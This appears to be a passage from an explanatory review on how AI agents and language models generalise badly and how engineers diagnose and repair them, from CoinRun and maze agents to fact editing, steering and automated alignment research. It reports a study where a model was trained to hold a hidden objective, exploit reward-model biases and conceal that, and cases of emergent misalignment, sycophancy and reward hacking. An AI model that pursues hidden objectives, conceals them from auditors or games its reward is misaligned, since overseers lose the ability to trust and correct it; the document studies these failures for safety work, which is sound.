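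The agents failed because the original 100,000 training levels varied in almost every respect except the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels, the agents missed it much less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

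Similar failures occurred in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although its training reward had not favoured colour over shape.

The claim that such an agent competently pursues the wrong goal is also a reading, and Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to check it. They calculated how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for some square on a grid, and if it were instead following a simple rule about the cell in front of it. For paths that led to the goal's old position, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was above 99.9%. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere, it was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

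### What an inspection could have shown

Langosco and colleagues also compared the trained CoinRun agent's value function estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

An engineer could have made this comparison before anyone tested the agent on moved coins, and it would have been a clear warning. But it required images that separated the coin from the end of the level, so someone had to already suspect that the agent might confuse the two.

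The available tools were less helpful without that suspicion. Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps, which highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. They judged that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin. The earlier CoinRun interface had shown that attributions can also have the wrong sign when two objects always appear together. An engineer who found a readable "coin" feature in such an agent might even have been wrongly reassured.

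In one experiment, a correct reading of the value function would still have given the wrong prediction. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The value was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, which suggests that the agent would stop there. Instead, it kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

The network had separate outputs for the value and the policy, which chose actions. Training had used the value to improve the policy, but the two had learned different shortcuts. The value depended mainly on whether the agent was at the wall, while the policy was to move right. These shortcuts were equivalent on the training levels. An accurate reading of one part of an agent can therefore fail to predict what the agent does.

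### Predicting preferences from training history

It may be possible to predict an agent's behaviour without looking inside it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents had a single goal, such as a red cross, while others trained on one goal and then another. Some mazes contained a distractor object that gave no reward. Brown and Young then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for each possible pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes the agent had not encountered before. They ran each test 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first.

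They wanted to know first whether these choices were coherent. They gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, in which the probability of choosing object A over object B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, means a probability of about 76%. No such scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object was preferred in each of the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these held-out pairs, excluding near ties. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

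This figure shows that the preferences were coherent, but not that they could have been predicted, because the scores came from watching the same agent in other test environments. To predict preferences from training alone, Brown and Young built a model that simulates how the value of each colour and shape changes as an agent trains. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million weights.

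The model resembles the influence formula for tile coding. Let φ be a list with a 1 for the goal's colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for everything else, and let φ′ be the same kind of list for another object. When training without a distractor raises the value of the goal, the value of the other object changes by this fraction of the increase:

(φ′·Mφ) / (φ·Mφ)

M is a table of how similarly the agents treat each pair of features. With the fitted table, training on a red cross raises the value of a blue cross by 63% as much as that of the red cross itself, but raises the value of a red ring by only 25% as much. The model therefore captures one of the main patterns in the data, that shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. It can also represent how preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

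When Brown and Young fitted the model to all the agents, it predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of pairs if reaching neither object counted as a possible outcome, and in 79.03% if they considered only the choice between the two objects. Removing the "neither" outcome doesn't change which object the model ranks higher, so the difference presumably comes from which pairs count as near ties. The 79.03% figure is probably the fairer comparison with 89.73%.

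Neither of the model's accuracy figures comes from held-out agents. However, Brown and Young also tested the model on training histories they had not used to fit it, and its average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Guessing that all three outcomes were equally likely gave an error of 0.368. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well as the full model, so there is only weak evidence that the model captures the effects of order.

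These predictions depend on knowing which features matter. Brown and Young built the mazes from colours and shapes, so they knew which features to list. Someone applying the method to CoinRun would have to think to list "the right-hand end" as a feature separate from the coin. All the agents also shared an architecture and learning algorithm, and each training history had only one agent. Still, given a list of likely features, the method can give a warning before training begins, whereas inspection requires a trained network.

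### Errors of recognition and errors of decision

Once an agent has failed, an engineer needs to know which part of it to change. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent into an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a decision policy, which turns features into actions. They measure each part's contribution by its regret, meaning the reward lost because of it:

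recognition regret = best possible value − best value possible with this encoder

decision regret = best value possible with this encoder − actual value

Recognition regret and decision regret add up to the agent's total shortfall. In a worked example, an agent moves between three states, and only the last one gives a reward. A perfect agent starting from the first state has a value of 4.263. An encoder that names a random state 10% of the time lowers the best achievable value to 3.992, so its recognition regret is 0.271. If the decision policy also acts at random 10% of the time, the value falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

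In real tasks, nobody knows the best possible value, so for failures in new environments, Hüyük and colleagues estimate it by retraining. They keep the original encoder and retrain only the decision policy in the new environment. The reward this recovers counts as decision regret, and any further reward from retraining both parts counts as recognition regret.

One test of this used mazes in which an agent had to find a key and open a door. During training, the door's colour always matched its position, but in testing every door was grey. An agent that saw the full image lost 0.911 of a possible 1, of which 0.647 was decision regret. Its encoder had kept the door's position but also its irrelevant colour, so the decision policy treated grey doors as unfamiliar. Another agent could not see where the door was and had to rely on colour. It lost 0.837, of which 0.607 was recognition regret, because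 no decision policy could recover information that the encoder had dropped. The split between the two kinds of regret varied a good deal from run to run.

The same distinction would be useful for the CoinRun agent. If its encoder still records the coin's position, retraining only the decision policy might be enough. Otherwise, the encoder has to change too. Retraining requires access to the new environment, so this method can diagnose known failures but not predict new ones.

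### Proofs about trees and networks

All these tests use a sample of situations. If a system is simple enough, an engineer can instead prove what it will do in every situation. Suppose a robot's policy is a decision tree that first checks for a hole ahead and stops the robot if there is one. Otherwise, it checks the battery and moves the robot only if the battery is low. An engineer can find the smallest change that would make a stationary robot move by going through every path that ends in "move" and counting the conditions that would have to change. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

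For a network, the same question can be much harder. A single rectified linear unit can check the condition "x or z is true, or y is false". With each input set to 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit computes max(0, y − x − z), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. A network can have one such unit for each of many conditions and output 1 minus the sum of the units' values, so its output is positive only if every condition holds.

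Finding the smallest change that makes this output positive would therefore also show whether all the conditions can hold together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, one of a large group of equally hard problems called NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares several such questions for systems with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. One question is which inputs form the smallest set that guarantees the present decision. In the example, "hole ahead" alone guarantees that the robot stops. Another is how many ways of filling in missing inputs lead to a given decision.

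| Question | Decision tree | Single-layer network | Network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the decision | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision | NP-complete | Quick | Harder still, under standard assumptions |
| Number of completions that give a decision | Quick | Very hard | Very hard |

Trees are easier than networks with several layers for two of these questions, and probably for all of them in some sense. But finding the smallest sufficient set is hard for a tree and easy for a network with one layer, so it makes little sense to call a type of system interpretable without saying what someone wants to know about it.

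The results describe the worst case, and many real networks may be easier to analyse. They also measure difficulty relative to the size of the system. A tree that decides whether an odd number of 20 inputs are true needs 2²⁰ (over a million) end points, whereas a network needs only about 20 hidden units. Replacing a network with a tree may therefore make the analysis easier for a system of a given size, but make the system itself enormous. A proof about a tree also covers only what the tree does with the inputs it receives, so it cannot show that "hole ahead" is true whenever there is a hole.

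### An audit for a planted objective

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model behaves, so inspectors have to rely on incomplete evidence. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone may miss a model that only appears to be aligned with what its developers want. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether inspectors could find such a problem.

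Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model an unwanted objective. The model learned from invented documents that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited biases that this further training had left out, so the objective had generalised. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

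Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed to find the objective.

This is some of the best evidence that an inspection can uncover a problem the inspectors were not told about. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the invented documents described the biases openly, so it is less clear how much of the success came from reading the network. The comparison is also weak because the other group had only one team. The teams knew there was something to find, whereas an engineer who inspects an ordinary model and finds nothing cannot tell whether the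 model is sound or the search was inadequate.

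## Repairing a system that generalises badly

A good repair stops the failure in new cases as well as in the ones the engineer worked on, leaves the rest of the system's behaviour unchanged, and lasts through further training. Blocking one bad move in one maze doesn't fix the failure in other mazes, and switching a robot off stops its useful behaviour along with its failures.

### Changing the features by hand

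The designer who cut three tiles at the thin wall can check all three requirements on paper. The cut works for positions the robot has never visited, but does nothing for other walls. Its side effects are limited to the three extra weights. As long as the tiles stay the same, further training cannot bring the leak back.

But the cut leaves the false values in place, so a robot on the right will keep walking up to the wall until it has learned new ones.

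Designers can add a feature instead of splitting one, but the side effects are different. Suppose the corridor robot stores one number for squares 4 and 5, and that number has settled at 1. A hole then opens in square 4, so any step from there ends the run with a reward of −1. Runs start in random squares, and the step size is 0.5. On the first fall, the temporal-difference error is −1 − 1 = −2. The designer could have prepared for this by giving the squares separate numbers, or by keeping the shared number and adding a feature for "square 4" with a weight of zero.

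| Repair | Square 4 after one fall | Square 5 after one fall |
|---|---|---|
| Separate numbers | 0 | 1 |
| Shared number plus a new feature | −1 | 0 |

The added feature corrects the value of square 4 after one fall, because the update changes two weights that both count towards it. But one of these is the shared number, so the same fall also wipes out the correct value of square 5. Further visits to both squares would eventually bring the shared number back to 1 and the new weight to −2. With separate numbers, square 4 takes several falls to approach −1, but square 5 is never affected. The designer can work this out before choosing, but with either repair the robot has to fall into the hole to learn the new values.

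### Blinding the CoinRun agent

A network has no list of features to edit, so an engineer first has to find which weights to change. The researchers who built the CoinRun interface tested their labels by editing the agent's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws and, in a separate edit, to enemies moving left.

Each label corresponded to a direction v in the activations of the third convolutional layer. The researchers removed whatever part of the activations a lay along that direction:

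a′ = a − ((a·v)/(v·v)) v

For example, if v is (1, 0), activations of (3, 2) become (0, 2). They built this subtraction into the next layer's weights, so it applied to every frame. The directions mostly matched single channels, so each edit roughly amounted to cutting the next layer's connections to one of the 32 channels.

They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed.

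| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit caused no measurable increase in any other kind of failure. The enemy edit was less precise, and collisions with enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97. The researchers pointed out that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have missed an enemy that was moving left and then turned round. The counts do not show whether this explains the whole increase.

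Neither edit worked completely. When the researchers left the agent unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, buzzsaws caused it to fail in 32.20% of levels. The buzzsaw edit produced only about 39% of the resulting increase in failures. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

These edits are good evidence that the labels were right, but they made the agent worse. Correcting an ability is harder than removing it, because the network has to compute something it did not compute before. For example, the agent had once mistaken its own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. The blinding edit might prevent that mistake, but it would also hide many real buzzsaws. The researchers listed it as an open question whether editing could improve such agents.

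The edit might also not have lasted. It cut the connections from the buzzsaw detector but left the detector in place, so further training on levels with buzzsaws could probably have rebuilt those connections.

### Redirecting a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that needed repair. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

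Mini and colleagues could partly predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two separate at some square, and based their predictions on three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 that were active at the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels encoded that position, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carried the cheese's position, but they also carried something else.

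The researchers could redirect the agent by setting one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often walked to the part of the maze matching that activation and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found.

Redirecting the agent like this does not repair it, because somebody has to know where the cheese is and supply its position. The edit is also a weaker signal than real cheese, which the agent was already ignoring in some mazes.

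Another of their methods is closer to a general repair. They calculated a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with and without cheese and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. A repair would need to make the agent seek the cheese more or the corner less.

| Change to the activations | Effect at the deciding square |
|---|---|
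| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to go to the corner |

Mini and colleagues had identified a real part of the agent's goal and could control it to some extent, but the two changes that worked would make the fault worse, and the two needed to repair it had no effect.

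Retraining looks much better for this kind of fault. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the same failure by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. They only had to suspect that the coin's position mattered, and needed no knowledge of the network.

### Editing facts in a language model

Language models seemed a more promising place for direct edits, because many of their errors are single facts. One well-known method, ROME, treats a feed-forward layer as a memory in which the subject of a sentence retrieves information about it. Suppose the layer has a matrix of weights W, and the activations for "Paris" are a list k. The layer outputs Wk, which helps the model to continue "Paris is located in" with "France". To make it output some other list v instead, an editor can change the weights to

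W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v. For another subject with activations k′, the output changes by (v − Wk) × (k·k′)/(k·k). As with tile coding, how far the edit spreads depends on how much the two inputs overlap. If k is (1, 0) for Paris and k′ is (0.6, 0.8) for Marseille, the output for Marseille changes 60% as much as the output for Paris. ROME refines this formula with statistics about how the model represents other subjects.

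*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) scores such edits in three ways. The rewrite score is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. The paraphrase score is the same measure for other wordings of the prompt, and the neighbourhood score measures whether answers about similar subjects, such as Marseille, stay the same. These scores cover new cases and side effects only narrowly, since every paraphrase keeps the subject's exact wording, and they do not measure whether an edit survives further training.

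ROME's developers chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the subject of the prompt, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. In one example, the noise lowered the probability that the model would place the Space Needle in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers brings back most of that probability, those layers presumably carry the fact, so they seem a natural place to edit it.

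Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already knew. They edited each fact in several different layers and compared the rewrite scores with the tracing results. In layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

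One reason is that the average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The practical conclusion still holds, because an engineer who used tracing to choose a layer would have gained nothing. They got similar results with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. They also tried four other versions of the task. Tracing was related to success in the version designed to match tracing most closely, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

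Causal tracing may still be right about which activations carry a fact. A later layer may be able to override information from an earlier one, so it may be possible to change a fact somewhere other than where it is stored. A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a fact is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines this inference, and Hase and colleagues' results already give a reason to doubt it. If an edit would have worked in nearly any layer, its success in one is poor evidence that the fact was there.

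Researchers are still interested in editing. Barez and colleagues include it, along with steering and monitoring, among the ways interpretability could support safety. But much of the recent work on repair concerns broad patterns of behaviour, which an engineer can't list one fact at a time.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training the language model GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a harmful case of generalisation in Sutton's sense.

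In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions. One model trained on bad car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect, although a reward gives much less information about how to behave than a written example does.

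To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare its activations before and after this fine-tuning. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each feature, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to every token's activations in one layer. Ten features could both produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones.

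The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features responded to sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character is one way to make bad car advice more likely, but it also makes that character's other behaviour more likely.

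Later studies support this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant directions before any misaligning fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that the fine-tuning created them.

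### Steering compared with a little good data

Steering a model away from these features repairs it, at least for the behaviour researchers measured. Vetter and colleagues steered normal models with single features and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them nearly back to normal. But too much steering makes a model incoherent. Wang and colleagues limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, which is still a high rate for a product. This kind of steering also doesn't change the weights, so someone has to apply it whenever the model runs.

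Retraining was simpler and removed almost all of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 more steps, with four examples per step. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, because of a single ambiguous case. When they used correct health advice instead of secure code, 0.5% were misaligned.

The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good health advice had mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but it had not fully corrected the original fault. On a wider set of questions, all the measured kinds of misbehaviour became less common, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

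It is less clear whether either repair would survive further training. If the malicious characters were in the model from the start, steering and retraining may only make them less active, and a later batch of flawed data could strengthen them again.

The internal features were more useful as a warning. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, but the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. An engineer watching the feature could have stopped to clean the data before the usual tests showed any problem. But Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and were comparing a model before and after a short, narrow round of training. They acknowledge that an unknown fault in a model with a longer training history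 would be harder to find.

### Steering during training

Developers can also use steering to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses persona vectors. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations in two groups of answers, such as flattering and plain ones. The developer adds this vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

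Adding flattery during training can prevent a model from learning it. Suppose the strength of the trait is 0 before training, and the training examples fit best when it is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning will change the weights until the strength reaches 1, where it will stay. If the developer instead adds 1 from outside during training, the examples already fit as far as this trait is concerned, so the training error doesn't push the weights towards flattery. When the developer removes the addition, the strength returns to 0.

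This relies on the vector capturing the trait accurately. If the training examples also contain a fault, such as insecure code, that lies along a different direction, the model can still learn that fault.

### Automated repair of ten failures

Most of these studies concern one fault each. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten, including deception, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and trying them on small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data.

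They tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at a time. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the n results, which is the nth root of their product. A method that scores 0.5 on all three benchmarks gets 0.5 overall, but one that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0 gets 0. This penalised methods that fixed only one form of the failure.

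Most of the agents' methods did not intervene on the model's internals. Of 1,601 proposals, 56% mainly used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and 28% used preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Only 24% used steering, though the share was 74% for sycophancy. Methods for jailbreaks often edited an activation direction associated with refusing requests.

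The best method for sycophancy used steering only to prepare the training. It pushed a copy of the model away from the sycophantic direction, then trained the model to match the copy's output probabilities. The finished model therefore needed no steering in use. To see which parts of such methods mattered, Chen and colleagues ran the search again with restrictions:

| What the agents could use | Best improvement in sycophancy |
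|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching an unsteered copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method, including steering | 26.4% |

Better data alone achieved little here, unlike in the quick recovery from emergent misalignment. This may be because Wang and colleagues were reversing a recent, narrow change, whereas sycophancy was already present in the model the agents started from.

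The evidence that steering itself helped is weaker. Each row of the table comes from one search on one small model, measured on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. When Chen and colleagues repeated searches for sycophancy in a related experiment, the results varied by more than the several-point gaps they were trying to measure. The difference between 18.7% and 26.4% could therefore be due to chance.

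### How well the automated repairs held up

The repairs carried over to new cases. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When another AI model questioned the repaired models in conversations of up to five turns, they misbehaved less in almost every comparison. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the average severity fell from 8.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Improving one benchmark at a time did not produce a repair that generalised.

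The side effects were more worrying than the claim of "largely preserving" capability suggests. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that caused a significant loss, but their tests were so small that a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. The repair for reward hacking also lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 10 points.

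Refusing too much was another problem. In a separate experiment, agents worked on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights. Chen and colleagues rejected the highest-scoring attempt because the resulting model refused harmless requests more often than the original. That attempt scored 48.02, while the best one they accepted scored 21.61. Of the 73 attempts they rejected, 69 had this fault.

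Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and the agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans addressed. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test about 150 methods per failure and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

The most practical test supports plain retraining. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and it could only create training data. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

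These repairs depend on measuring the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks that are hard to supervise, where automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that already have good tests. They did not check whether their repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a common way to make a language model more capable.

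## Policies learned in a readable form

Changing a trained network is hard partly because nobody chose its internal parts. A programmatic policy avoids some of this difficulty because its designers choose its form, either a program or a decision tree, and leave only the details to training.

### Finding a program by imitating a network

Searching for a good program is harder than training a network, because changing one symbol can leave a program's behaviour the same or ruin it, so the search can't rely on gradual improvement. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) therefore trained a network first and then searched for a program that copied it. They tested the method in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where a policy read 29 sensors and controlled the steering and acceleration.

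People first write a sketch, a template that limits which programs the search can produce. For TORCS, the sketch allowed only programs that switch between PID controllers. These are standard engineering devices that move a quantity towards a target by adding three terms, based on the current gap, the sum of recent gaps and how fast the quantity is changing. The search had to find the numbers in each controller and the conditions for switching between them. It went as follows:

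1. Train a network to drive by reinforcement learning, and record its sensor readings and actions over one lap.
2. Find several programs that give similar actions for those readings, try each on the track, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Generate programs with a similar structure, tune their numbers, and keep the one whose actions are closest to the network's across all the recorded readings.
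4. Drive a lap with this program, run the network on the readings that the program met, and add the network's actions to the record.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

The fourth step is needed because the program makes mistakes that the network doesn't. If the program steers towards a wall, the network's lap contains no example of how to steer away. In the twelve hours allowed, the search found no program that could finish a race when either this step or the sketch was left out. On the easier of two tracks, imitating the network produced a program that took just over one minute per lap, compared with just over two minutes for a program found by searching for reward directly.

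### What the driving program does

One of the resulting programs for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it aims for 0.40. In both cases it then calculates

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − speed now) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous speed − speed now)

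A reader can work out by hand that the last term never exceeds 48.79 and the first never exceeds 3.97 × 0.44, or about 1.75. Verma and colleagues used automated tools to prove that the output always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. They also proved that when the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They knew of no tool that could check their network in a reasonable time.

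Neither proof shows that the car will stay on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car and the track as well as the program. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on acceleration made no practical difference, because the simulator cuts off extreme values anyway.

The programs were slower than the networks on the tracks used for training but could finish races on tracks that neither had seen:

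| Track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 per lap | 1:02 per lap |
| CG track 2 (unseen) | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:41 per lap |
| E-Road (unseen) | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:52 per lap |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 per lap | 2:39 per lap |
| Alpine 2 (unseen) | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:17 per lap |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | Crashed after 3,232 m | 3:20 per lap |

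The programs also coped better with faulty sensors. When the experimenters blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors half the time on CG-Speedway-1, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976.

### Extracting and verifying a decision tree

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, uses a similar loop to copy a network into a decision tree. It gives the most weight to states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes the weight on each state as the average Q-value of its actions minus the lowest one. Suppose a robot has two actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9 in one state, and 1.0 and −1.0 at the edge of a hole. The weights are 0.05 and 1, so copying the network correctly at the hole counts 20 times as much.

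A tree is convenient to verify because each path through it ends in a single action, so the tree divides all possible states into regions where the policy always does the same thing. If the designer also has equations for how the environment responds, a program can search for a starting state that leads to failure. If the search covers every case and finds none, the policy is safe under those equations. Bastani and colleagues used this approach to prove that one of their trees never loses a toy version of Pong. The convenience of verifying trees fits the earlier complexity results on trees and networks.

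Verifying a tree doesn't require anyone to understand it. Kohler and colleagues complain that VIPER's trees can have too many nodes for a person to follow. Their own method, INTERPRETER, limits the tree's size, turns it into a short Python program, and allows tests that compare two quantities. For example, if a paddle should move up whenever the ball is above it, one test comparing their heights is enough. A tree that can test only one height at a time has to approximate this rule with many tests, such as whether the ball is above 50 and whether the paddle is below 50.

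This made a large difference on Atari games, where trees without such comparisons scored far below the networks. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight games, but they failed to control two simulated walking robots. Kohler and colleagues also found no benefit from VIPER's weighting, although its inventors had reported that it produced smaller trees in their version of Pong.

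Even a small decision tree that copies a policy perfectly can misrepresent how the policy works. Kohler and colleagues extracted a tree from an expert's schedule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The tree gave exactly the same doses, but its first test was whether the nitrogen level minus the number of days since sowing was below −17.5. Other tests subtracted grain weight or biomass from nitrogen. These tests happened to pick out the right days in the simulated fields. If nitrogen had varied for some other reason, the tree would probably have changed the timing of the doses, whereas the expert's schedule depends only on the number of days since sowing.

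### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A readable policy is most useful when it reveals something that nobody thought to test. This happened in Pong, one of the oldest and most studied games in reinforcement learning. Each player tries to hit a ball past the opponent's paddle, and the first to score 21 points wins.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents agents called SCoBots, which make decisions in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. The second uses human-written functions to compute values such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third uses these values to choose an action, with a small network trained by reinforcement learning that VIPER then converts into a decision tree.

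In one Pong position, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This seemed odd, so the researchers looked at how the opponent moved. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, and their heights had a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore play well by keeping level with the opponent. The researchers suggest that the paddle may even have been a more reliable cue than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

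They then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. The SCoBots fell to about the level of random play, and so did ordinary networks trained on screen images. On the normal game, those networks had beaten the opponent by an average of 16.4 points, compared with 14.6 for a human player. Hiding the opponent does not make the ball harder to return, so the networks had learned the same shortcut.

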